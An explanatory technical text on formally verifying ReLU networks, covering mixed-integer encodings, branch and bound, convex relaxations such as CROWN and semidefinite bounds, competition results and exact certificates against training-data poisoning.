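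In a trained network the weights are constants, so every step except ReLU is linear. Let $z$ be the sum that enters a ReLU unit and $a=\max(0,z)$ its output. Suppose a quick calculation has shown that $z$ stays between $l<0$ and $u>0$ for all allowed inputs. One extra variable $\delta$, which must be 0 or 1, then records the unit's mode:

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le u\,\delta,\qquad a\le z-l\,(1-\delta).$$

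If $\delta=1$, the inequalities force $a=z$ and $z\ge 0$. If $\delta=0$, they force $a=0$ and $z\le 0$. Optimisation researchers call this a big-M formulation because a large enough constant (here $u$ or $-l$) switches off the constraint that should not apply. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) uses a single constant $M$, the larger of $-l$ and $u$, for both.

Together with each layer's linear equations and the input limits, these inequalities form a mixed-integer linear program whose maximum is $J^\ast$. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes big-M as the most widely used encoding for ReLU. It is compact, with one binary variable and a handful of inequalities per unit. But according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), its relaxation is often weak, which can slow solvers down.

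Many units need no binary variable because they are stable, meaning that they either always pass their input on unchanged ($l\ge 0$) or always output zero ($u\le 0$). *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) counts one binary variable for each unstable unit, so a network with thousands of units may still be manageable if nearly all of them are stable.

The solver therefore needs good values of $l$ and $u$ before it starts. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes two ways to get them. Interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through the layers, is fast but gives loose limits. Solving a linear program for the smallest and largest sum at each unit takes longer but gives tighter limits. Loose limits in one layer also loosen the limits in later layers. Tightening the limits of a unit already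 known to be stable does not improve the encoding, so the slow calculation is worthwhile only where interval arithmetic cannot show that the unit is stable.

### Branch and bound

To solve the program, the solver first lets every $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation has only linear constraints, so the solver can find its maximum quickly. For a single unit, the relaxed constraints allow any output from the true ReLU value up to the line

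$$a=\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

which meets the ReLU function only at $z=l$ and $z=u$. The solver then picks a unit and splits the problem in two, setting $\delta=0$ in one half and $\delta=1$ in the other. It computes a bound for each half and goes on splitting where necessary. This procedure is called branch and bound.

A network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 is enough to show how it works. Let

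$$J=\max(0,x)-2\max\big(0,x-\tfrac12\big),$$

and let the limit be 0.6. $J$ rises to 0.5 at $x=½$ and falls afterwards, so $J^\ast=0.5$ and the property holds. The relaxation allows the first ReLU to output as much as $(x+1)/2$. The second ReLU enters with a minus sign, so the maximum depends on its smallest possible output, for which the relaxation is exact. The relaxed maximum is 0.75, at $x=½$. Running the real network on that input gives 0.5. After one calculation the solver has $L=0.5$ and $U=0.75$, with the limit of 0.6 between them.

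The solver now splits on the first ReLU. With $\delta=0$, $x$ cannot be positive and $J$ is at most 0. With $\delta=1$, the unit outputs $x$ and $J$ is at most 0.5. Every allowed input falls into at least one of these cases, so $U$ drops to the larger of the two bounds, 0.5. $U$ now equals $L$, so the search ends without a split on the second ReLU. If the solver had started with valid but wider limits than necessary for the first ReLU, −3 and 3, the initial $U$ would have been 1.75.

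In optimisation, $L$ is called the primal bound, because it comes from an actual solution, and $U$ is called the dual bound. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) describes branch and bound as bounding the objective between the two. The solver raises $L$ whenever it finds a more harmful input. It can discard any subproblem whose upper bound is no higher than $L$, because no input in it can be more harmful than the worst one found so far. $U$ is the largest upper bound among the remaining subproblems, or $L$ if that is higher. The method is useful only if it can discard most combinations of modes in large groups.

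### How large a network complete verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) concludes that the most successful tools keep the branching but usually replace the linear program with linear bound propagation. This method passes linear bounds from layer to layer and runs fast on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged about 140 seconds.

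The tool Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The networks in the competition ranged in size from about a hundred parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. Parameter counts can be misleading because a large network may have few inputs that can vary. Some image generators had up to 68 million parameters but only five such inputs. The largest network, VGGNet16, takes images with about 150,000 input values, but some of its properties allow changes to just one pixel, as Kaulen and colleagues explain in the 2025 report.

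A group of 400 instances on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and thousands of variable inputs is a better guide. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsettled in the entire track, so it must have settled at least 191 of these 400. The organisers of these benchmarks had already filtered out the easy images, which the incomplete method CROWN could verify alone.

The number of unstable units often matters more than the size of the network. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites a network to make stable units unstable without changing the function it computes. The new network is harder to verify, and its instances came with three times the original time limit.

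Ladner and colleagues also report what happens when a complete verifier has to process a whole test set. They describe six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, each with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, under changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per colour value:

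| Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, since any image that timed out may be robust. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider network may be more robust.

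### Encoding a whole training run

In their 2026 paper on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues apply the same idea to training. They write the changes to the data, every training step and the final test as constraints of a single program. The initial weights and the order of the examples are constants.

The program begins with the attacker's choices. For each training example $i$ with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$ (0 or 1), a binary variable $s_i$ records whether the attacker changes it:

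$$\sum_i s_i\le n,\qquad x_i-\epsilon s_i\le\tilde x_i\le x_i+\epsilon s_i,\qquad y_i(1-s_i)\le\tilde y_i\le y_i(1-s_i)+s_i.$$

If $s_i=0$, the example keeps its features and label. If $s_i=1$, each feature can move by up to $\epsilon$ and the label can be 0 or 1. Setting $\epsilon=0$ leaves only label flips.

The next step is the forward pass, in which the network computes its scores. Each ReLU unit needs the same four inequalities as before, but with a separate binary variable for every example at every training step. The weights are now variables too, so the weighted sums contain products of variables.

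For classification, Sosnin and colleagues train with the hinge loss,

$$\ell=\max\big(0,\;1-(2\tilde y-1)\,f\big),$$

where $f$ is the score. The loss is zero when the score has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. This is another ReLU, so one binary variable $h$ is enough to encode whether the loss is active. Its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-(2\tilde y-1)h$. (The paper prints $-2\tilde y h$, apparently a slip, since that would give every example of class 0 a gradient of zero.)

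The backward pass carries this derivative back through the layers. A ReLU unit passes it on if the unit is active and blocks it otherwise, so the program can reuse the $\delta$ from the forward pass and needs no new binary variables, though it does need more products of unknowns. The weight update is then a linear equation that subtracts the step size times the average gradient from the old weights.

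After the last update, the program evaluates the final weights on the test set. One binary variable per test point records the predicted class, and the objective counts the errors. To represent an attacker who wants to stop the model from learning, the objective can instead be the total training loss over all steps.

The products make this a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. The solver relaxes each product of two continuous unknowns using the ranges of the factors, and it can split those ranges as well as the binary variables. The program itself contains no approximations, so its maximum is the exact $J^\ast$ for that training run. Other training algorithms, such as Adam, would need additional variables for the quantities they carry from step to step.

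### Tightening the constants and searching for attacks

Every big-M constraint in the program needs valid bounds on some quantity, and those bounds widen with each layer and training step. The bounds on the final test scores affect the relaxation most. Sosnin and colleagues tighten them by solving auxiliary problems for the largest and smallest score an attacker could cause. Doing this for every test point would require solving two problems per point, each about as hard as the original.

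They avoid this by introducing one artificial test point, which can lie anywhere in a region containing all the real ones. Its largest and smallest possible scores are valid limits for the whole test set, so solving two auxiliary problems is enough. Dividing the test points into groups, for instance by class, gives tighter limits but requires two problems per group. If the solver runs out of time on an auxiliary problem, its current bound is still valid.

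If the attacker can replace examples with arbitrary new ones, a direct encoding needs very wide limits for all $N$ training examples, because any of them might be replaced. Sosnin and colleagues instead keep the $N$ original examples, with tight limits, and add $n$ artificial examples with wide limits. In each update, binary variables select which original gradients the artificial examples' gradients replace. Only $n$ examples then have wide limits, however large the training set is.

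These changes lower $U$. To raise $L$, the method uses a heuristic that searches over the poisoned data alone, because the data determine everything else in the program. A general solver may spend much of its time on weights and activations that have only one possible value once the data are known. The heuristic takes the best attack so far, swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones, retrains the model on many such variants at once on a graphics processor, and passes any improvement to the solver. If it finds none, it tries larger swaps.

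When a label-flipping attacker can change only a few labels, the heuristic eventually tries every possible set of flips, and the worst result it finds is exactly $J^\ast$. With 100 training examples and two classes, there are 4,087,976 ways to flip at most four labels and 1.27 billion ways to flip at most six. At a hypothetical 10,000 training runs per second, trying them all would take about 7 minutes for up to four flips and 35 hours for up to six. Sosnin and colleagues put the practical limit at about four flips.

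### Results on three small datasets

All the experiments use linear models, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads per instance.

| Dataset | Training and test examples | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements, two classes) | 80 and 20 | Replace 8 examples with arbitrary ones | Tightening lowered $U$ faster; the heuristic found strong attacks quickly |
| Diabetes (predicting disease progression) | 320 and 89 | Change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each | Optimal attack found; training loss oscillates |
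| Halfmoons (two interlocking synthetic classes) | 100 and 40 | Flip $n$ labels | Optimality proved only for $n<6$ |

On Iris, the tighter constants had little effect on the attacks the solver found, as expected, since they change only the relaxation. Adding the heuristic substantially reduced the time to prove optimality.

Even the small Iris model needs 500 binary variables in the basic encoding. Training takes four passes through 80 examples in batches of 20, which makes 16 updates and 320 loss calculations. The encoding uses 320 binary variables for the losses, 160 for the attacker's choices and 20 for the test predictions. A hidden layer of 50 ReLU units could add as many as 17,000 more, as well as products of unknown weights and activations. This is why the experiments stop at linear models. No straight line can separate the Halfmoons classes, so the linear model for that dataset receives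 nine features computed from the two original coordinates.

The solver could handle 50 changed labels on Diabetes but not six on Halfmoons. There are about 10^59 ways to choose 50 of the 320 Diabetes examples, too many to search exhaustively, but the task has a linear structure that makes it easier to solve. It is a regression task with squared loss, so with a linear model and unchanged features, each update is linear in the weights and labels. The final weights are therefore a linear function of the changed labels however long training lasts, and no loss needs a binary variable. On Halfmoons, each flip can switch hinge losses on or off at every later step. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the failure at six or more flips to weaker relaxations.

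On Halfmoons, the solver improves only modestly on exhaustive search. It proved optimality for up to five flips, about one more than is feasible by retraining on every candidate dataset. For larger budgets, its advantage is the upper bound it provides, because an unfinished exhaustive search proves nothing about the datasets it has not tried.

### What a solver returns when it stops early

At six or more flips, the solver returned a sound certificate, while the earlier incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in all of these settings. Under the same attack, the solver's bound can never be worse than theirs, because its big-M constants come from the same kind of calculation they use, which makes its first relaxation at least as tight before any branching.

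Exact and incomplete methods therefore form a continuum. A solver that stops before its first split has computed one relaxation, as an incomplete method does. Further splits can lower $U$ but never raise it, and if the search finishes, $U=J^\ast$ up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

The solver also shows how much a longer search could tighten the upper bound. Since $J^\ast$ is at least $L$, the bound can fall by at most $U-L$. If $J$ counts errors, it must be a whole number, so a bound of 7.8 proves that there are at most 7 errors. An attack that causes 7 errors would then prove that the worst case is exactly 7, even though the relaxation's bound is still 7.8.

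Researchers have long used mixed-integer programs to get bounds without solving them exactly. For its larger networks, *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) compared the bounds available before branching instead of solving the problems exactly. Across 100 instances, extra inequalities designed for ReLU improved the basic bound by more than 15% on average and took about 2.5 times as long. The solver's own general-purpose inequalities improved it by about 18% but took almost a hundred times as long.

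VNN-COMP shows how much further search can add. Ladner and colleagues include a deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, which looks for an attack, tries two versions of linear bound propagation and then stops. It settled 1,551 instances in the regular track but proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of the difference may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. It is sensible to try a quick attack and a quick bound first, and to search only when they don't settle the instance. The competition tool NNV does this by moving from loose relaxations to tighter ones and then, where possible, to exact analysis.

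### Exact certificates for infinitely wide networks

Encoding every update makes the program grow with the length of training. LabelCert avoids this by working with the support vector machine that is equivalent to an infinitely wide network. It covers graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, from the features of each node and its neighbours. The predicted class of a test point $t$ is the sign of

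$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\tilde y_i\,Q(t,i),$$

where the labels are now −1 or 1 and $Q(t,i)$ measures the similarity between $t$ and training example $i$, as determined by the design of the network. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ solve a convex optimisation problem that depends on the labels.

The optimal solutions of a convex problem are exactly the points that satisfy certain conditions. LabelCert replaces the training steps in the attacker's problem with these conditions. It then rewrites the products of labels and coefficients as linear constraints with binary variables. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* emphasises that none of these changes is a relaxation, so the certificate is exact for the support vector machine. LabelCert can certify one test point at a time or look for the single set of label flips that does the most damage across many points. *Provable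 Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a related mixed-integer program for attackers who change the features of nodes.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues scaled to much larger datasets by regularising the support vector machine so strongly that all the coefficients are equal, whatever the labels. Computing the certificate then involves no inner optimisation problem, though such strong regularisation can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they certified some test points against up to 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set. However, the infinitely wide network in that experiment had no nonlinear activation and took its input features from another network trained without labels.

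The price of the approximation is that real networks have finite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a bound on the difference between the outputs of the network and the support vector machine. If the narrowest layer has $w$ units, the difference is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt w}$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. This expression is about 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million, so making the network a thousand times wider reduces it only by a factor of about 16. The actual error also depends on an unspecified constant.

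Sosnin and colleagues say that the approximation may make the guarantees incomplete for finite networks, but it can also make them unsound. If the support vector machine classifies a test point correctly by a margin of 0.01 under the worst label flips, and the real network's score differs by 0.02, the network may misclassify the point despite the certificate. Transferring the guarantee to the real network would require a numerical bound on this difference that holds for every allowed set of labels, and a worst-case margin larger than that bound.

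## Bounding the output of a trained network

When an exact search would take too long, a relaxation can still give an upper bound, and tighter relaxations usually take longer to compute. The trade-off is easy to see on a network small enough to solve by hand, which Lorenz and colleagues use as an example. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the attacker can set each to any value from 0 to 2. The network computes

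$$x_3=x_1+x_2,\qquad x_4=x_1-x_2,\qquad J=\max(0,x_4)-\max(0,x_3).$$

### Three upper bounds for one network

The simplest method records only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Here $x_3$ lies between 0 and 4, and $x_4$ between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, the first term of $J$ is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so $J\le 2$.

A linear bound keeps track of the inputs. Since $x_3$ is never negative, its ReLU outputs exactly $x_1+x_2$. $x_4$ can have either sign, so its ReLU is unstable, and the line from the relaxation in the previous section replaces it: $\max(0,x_4)\le(x_4+2)/2$. Then

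$$J\le\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2}-(x_1+x_2)=1-\frac{x_1}{2}-\frac{3x_2}{2}\le 1.$$

The exact maximum is $J^\ast=0$. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $J=(x_1-x_2)-(x_1+x_2)=-2x_2$. Otherwise $J=-(x_1+x_2)$. Neither is ever positive, and setting both inputs to 0 gives $J=0$.

| Method | Upper bound | Limit of 1.5 | Limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | Not certified | Not certified |
| Linear bound | 1 | Certified | Not certified |
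| Exact | 0 | Certified | Certified |

The network meets both limits, but intervals confirm neither, and of these three methods only the exact one confirms the stricter limit.

The interval bound of 2 combines $x_4=2$, which requires $x_1=2$, with $x_3=0$, which requires $x_1=0$. Interval bounds ignore that $x_3$ and $x_4$ depend on the same inputs. The linear bound keeps this dependence but replaces the unstable ReLU with a straight line that bounds it from above. The linear bound reaches its maximum at $x_1=x_2=0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the line allows 1.

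### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the first method to a whole network. Suppose a unit computes $z=b+\sum_i w_ia_i$ and each $a_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The largest possible $z$ combines the upper limits of the values with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights:

$$u_z=b+\sum_{w_i>0}w_iu_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_il_i.$$

Swapping $u_i$ and $l_i$ gives the lower limit $l_z$. The ReLU then turns the interval $[l_z,u_z]$ into $[\max(0,l_z),\max(0,u_z)]$. The whole calculation takes about twice as much computation as running the network.

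If the inputs can vary independently, as they do in the example, the intervals for the first layer are exact. The bounds become loose when a later layer combines quantities that cannot all reach their limits at once, and each further layer can make them looser.

### The triangle relaxation

For an unstable ReLU with input $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the upper line from the previous section and the constraints $a\ge 0$ and $a\ge z$ on the output $a$ enclose a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over this range. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

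Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the maximisation of $J$ into a linear program. The program keeps all other equations, including every linear relation between layers, but lets $a$ at each unstable unit lie anywhere in the triangle, not only on the ReLU's graph. On the worked example its maximum is 1, the same as the linear bound, because only the triangle's upper edge matters there.

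The linear program grows only in proportion to the number of units. However, each triangle requires limits $l$ and $u$, and finding the tightest limits this relaxation allows means solving two more linear programs per unit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a practical network may have millions of units and therefore require millions of these programs.

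### CROWN and backward substitution

Linear bound propagation avoids the solver by using just one upper and one lower line for each unit. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which works backwards from the output. To bound $J$ from above, CROWN replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is a linear expression in the outputs of the layer before. CROWN repeats the substitution until only the inputs remain:

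$$J\le c+\sum_i A_ix_i.$$

If each input can move by up to $\epsilon$ from its original value $x_{0,i}$, the maximum of the right-hand side is

$$c+\sum_i A_ix_{0,i}+\epsilon\sum_i|A_i|.$$

In the worked example, both original inputs are 1, $\epsilon=1$, $c=1$, and the coefficients are $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac32$. The bound is $1-2+2=1$, as before.

A unit's lower line can be $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin, the earlier method of Weng and colleagues, uses the slope of the upper line. CROWN uses 1 if $u>-l$ and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. Zhang and colleagues report that this increased the distance they could certify by up to 26%.

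A smaller area does not always give a tighter bound, though. Take the one-input network from the previous section, $J=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. Linear bounds give

$$J\le\frac{x+1}{2}-2\alpha\left(x-\frac12\right).$$

The second ReLU's input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so CROWN sets the slope $\alpha$ to 0 and gets a bound of 1. Fast-Lin uses a slope of ¼ and gets 0.75, the same bound as the linear program. A later version of CROWN, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule.

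The lines for a unit depend on its $l$ and $u$, so CROWN has to bound each layer before the next. Each of these calculations goes back to the inputs, so the total work grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman and colleagues explain. CROWN is still fast. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could certify a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also works for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, because it needs only a line above the function and a line below it.

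*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) tightens $l$ and $u$ by running the network on random allowed inputs and using the observed range of each unit. With a stated confidence of at least 99%, it certifies distances up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods do. But samples can miss the extremes. If the estimated range of $x_4$ were −1.8 to 1.8, the upper line would be $(x_4+1.8)/2$. At $x_4=2$ this gives 1.9, less than the real output of 2. A bound computed this way may be false, so the method is not strictly sound.

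### Dual bounds

A linear program's maximum is an upper bound on $J^\ast$, but the best solution a solver has found so far may not be. In the worked example, the triangle allows $x_1=x_2=1$ with an output of 1 from the unstable unit, which gives $J=-1$. If a solver stopped there and reported −1 as an upper bound, the bound would be invalid because $J^\ast=0$.

Dual methods approach the relaxation's maximum from above, so the user can stop them at any time. To build a dual bound for the example, let $z$ stand for the input of the unstable unit and allow it to differ from $x_1-x_2$. A multiplier $\mu$ puts a price on the difference:

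$$g(\mu)=\max_{x,z}\Big[\max(0,z)-x_1-x_2+\mu\,(x_1-x_2-z)\Big].$$

The maximum is over $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 to 2 and $z$ from −2 to 2. Whenever $z=x_1-x_2$, the last term is zero and the expression equals $J$, so $g(\mu)\ge J^\ast$ for every $\mu$.

If $\mu$ is between −1 and 1, both inputs are 0 at the maximum and $z$ is at one end of its range, so $g(\mu)$ is the larger of $2\mu$ and $2-2\mu$. At $\mu=0$ the bound is 2, the same as the interval bound. Raising $\mu$ in steps of 0.1 lowers it to 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4. The method can stop at 1.4 because that bound certifies the limit of 1.5. The best choice is $\mu=½$, where the bound is 1.

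This calculation cannot get below the triangle's bound, even though it used the exact ReLU function. Salman and colleagues proved the general result that, for ReLU and several other common activations, the best dual bound of this kind equals the optimum of the tightest relaxation that treats each activation separately. They also showed that CROWN amounts to choosing the multipliers by a rule in a single backward pass, without optimising them.

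### The convex relaxation barrier

IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and these dual methods therefore cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable ReLU and the best values of $l$ and $u$ that such programs can provide. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

To find out how much it matters, they solved these linear programs in full, which took more than 22 processor-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives bounds on the worst-case error rate for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The first two columns of bounds come from a mixed-integer solver with a time limit of one hour, and the last column from a fast dual method.

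| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Solver's lower bound | Solver's upper bound | Best triangle bound | Fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best triangle bound is at least 27 points too high. Solving the relaxation perfectly lowers the fast method's bound by less than 10 points. For the last network, the best triangle bound is within three points of the exact error rate because training made the relaxation tight. In a second experiment, on ten images per dataset, Salman and colleagues compared the certified distance with the distance of the smallest successful attack they could find. For MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images,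 the attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance.

The barrier applies to relaxations that relate each activation's output only to its own summed input. A convex relaxation that uses more information can give tighter bounds.

### Keeping the inputs of each unit

In the worked example, the triangle connects the unstable unit's output $a$ only to the difference $x_1-x_2$. It discards the separate values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the tightest convex relaxation that keeps them, given an interval for each. For this unit, their theorem gives two upper limits:

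$$a\le x_1,\qquad a\le 2-x_2.$$

The average of these bounds is the triangle's upper edge, $(x_1-x_2+2)/2$. The first bound alone gives $J\le x_1-(x_1+x_2)=-x_2\le 0$, and 0 is the true maximum of $J$.

The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so the method adds them only as needed. It solves a relaxation, finds the inequality that the solution violates most, adds it and solves again. Finding this inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

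Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested the idea on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, excluding those the network misclassified. On the 6x100 network, DeepPoly, a method much like CROWN, certified 160 images, taking 0.7 seconds per image. The triangle linear program certified 201 at 50.5 seconds per image. DeepPoly with one round of the new inequalities certified 279 at 8.7 seconds per image, and the linear program with three rounds certified 429 at 137 seconds per image. The attack failed on 842 images, so the true number of robust images lies between 429 and 842. The improved DeepPoly certified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks and was much faster on all seven. The new inequalities can therefore get past the barrier without an exact search.

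### Considering several units together

Other methods keep relations between the outputs of different units in a layer. One of them, k-ReLU, handles up to $k$ unstable units together. The worked example has only one unstable unit, so k-ReLU doesn't help and the bound stays at 1.

Joint relaxations can represent more functions exactly than triangle relaxations can. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), every convex piecewise-linear function of one input has a network whose triangle relaxation is exact, which is not true of interval relaxations. Joint relaxations extend this to non-convex ones. With two inputs, however, no network that computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has an exact triangle relaxation. This function appears in the worked example, where $J=\max(x_1,x_2)-x_1-2x_2$.

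But joint relaxations are incomplete too. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved this even for the tightest possible relaxation of each whole layer. In their example, the first layer has two ReLU outputs, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both possible, but their midpoint (1, 1) is not. A convex region that contains the two possible pairs must contain the midpoint as well. Suppose the later layers compute

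$$J=-|v_1-1|-|v_2-1|.$$

The true maximum of $J$ is −1, but the relaxation includes the impossible point (1, 1), where $J=0$. Its bound is therefore at least 0, so it cannot prove that $J$ is negative.

Mao and colleagues showed that this gap can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together still leaves a gap for some networks. Exactness can be restored either by rewriting the network with additional ReLU units that leave its function unchanged or by splitting the input region into convex pieces. In the worked example, splitting at $x_1=x_2$ leaves two linear problems, each with a maximum of 0. Splitting the input is the branching step of branch and bound, which β-CROWN combines with linear bound propagation.

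### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxation keeps information about products of quantities. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $a$ satisfies

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a(a-z)=0,$$

and these conditions are exact, since the product is zero only if $a$ equals 0 or $z$. An input between 0 and 2 satisfies $x^2\le 2x$. The relaxation treats each product as a new variable, so that all the constraints become linear. It then requires the table of products to be positive semidefinite, which means that the entries could be the dot products of a set of vectors.

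In this picture each quantity has its own vector, and a vector of length 1 represents the number 1. The value of a quantity is the dot product of its vector with this unit vector. The relaxation would be exact if all the vectors were parallel. It is loose because some vectors point in other directions, which makes them longer than the absolute values of their quantities.

The ReLU function can be written as $(z+|z|)/2$. In the relaxation, the length of the vector for $z$ takes the place of $|z|$. For the worked example, with the constraints that Maleki and colleagues set out in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, the maximum is

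$$\frac{4}{\sqrt3}-2\approx 0.31.$$

It occurs at $x_1\approx0.42$ and $x_2\approx0.04$. There $x_4$ has a value of about 0.38 but its vector has a length of about 1.15, which allows the unit to output 0.77 instead of 0.38. The bound of 0.31 is enough to certify the limit of 0.5.

Semidefinite programs are slow to solve. For MNIST networks with 500 hidden units, Maleki and colleagues needed about 35 minutes per wrong class on a six-core processor, and one image can require checks against nine classes. According to Salman and colleagues, the triangle program can also give a tighter bound than a semidefinite program, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

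### Is piecewise linearity itself the problem?

All the methods so far take the ReLU network as given. Leino argues that such networks are inherently difficult to certify efficiently because they are piecewise linear. Their decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, consist of flat pieces that meet at corners. The points at a fixed Euclidean (straight-line) distance $\epsilon$ from such a boundary form a surface that curves around each corner. A method that can certify only regions with flat sides cannot match this surface, so it misses some robust points.

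Leino proves this for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant $K$, the most that the lead of the predicted class can change per unit of distance. The method certifies a point if the lead there is at least $\epsilon K$. For example, a network with a lead of $|\max(x_1,x_2)|$ and $K=1$ has the boundary $\max(x_1,x_2)=0$, which has a corner at the origin. The corner is the closest boundary point to $(0.8\epsilon,\,0.8\epsilon)$ and is about $1.13\epsilon$ away, so the point is robust. But the lead there is only $0.8\epsilon$, so the method does not certify it.

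The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Where ten flat pieces meet at right angles, the method certifies nothing in a cube of side $\epsilon$ just outside the corner. By Leino's formula, only about 0.25% of that cube is within $\epsilon$ of the corner.

A larger network can approximate the curve with many small flat pieces. On a synthetic dataset with two inputs, two hidden units were enough to represent an ideal boundary, but Leino needed 200 to certify nearly all the points. Leino therefore recommends smooth activation functions. Among all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, every decision boundary can be represented by at least one function that this kind of certificate handles exactly.

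Leino suggests, but does not prove, that the same limitation applies to linear relaxations such as Fast-Lin. The argument also depends on Euclidean distance. If the attacker can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ independently, as in the worked example, the robust region of a piecewise-linear network has flat sides too. At the corner above, the point $(0.8\epsilon,\,0.8\epsilon)$ is then only $0.8\epsilon$ from the boundary, so the Lipschitz certificate correctly does not certify it. Leino therefore gives a good reason to try smooth activations against Euclidean attacks, but does not prove that ReLU networks are hard to certify quickly against every attack.

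### Trying cheap bounds first

A cascade runs a cheap sound method on every input and a more expensive one only on those still undecided. If the cheap method takes time $T_1$ per input and certifies a share $p$ of them, and the expensive one takes $T_2$, the average time is

$$T_1+(1-p)\,T_2.$$

This is less than $T_2$ whenever $T_1<p\,T_2$. A very cheap method is thus worth running first even if it rarely succeeds.

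Maleki and colleagues tested cascades on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. They had trained neither network for the semidefinite method they used for certification, but network B's training favoured the linear-programming (LP) method that came first in the cascade.

| Method | Network A: certified | Network A: minutes per image | Network B: certified | Network B: minutes per image |
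|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP method alone | 42% | Not reported | 82% | Not reported |
| Semidefinite alone | 88% | 329 | 88% | 329 |
| LP, then semidefinite | 88% | 191 | 88% | 59 |
| LP, then semidefinite in stages | 88% | 134 | 88% | 42 |
| The same, skipping some stages | 88% | 111 | 88% | 35 |

The simplest cascade saved 42% of the time on network A and 82% on network B without losing any certified accuracy, which was 88% for both. An attack succeeded on 12% of the tested images for network B, so its worst-case accuracy on those images is exactly 88%. The attack succeeded on 10% for network A, so its worst-case accuracy is between 88% and 90%.

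The savings equal the shares that the LP method certified because the reported times are the undecided share multiplied by the average semidefinite time (58% of 329 minutes is 191, and 18% is 59). This calculation omits the LP method's small running time and is based on the assumption that undecided images take no longer than average. If harder images take longer, the real savings are smaller.

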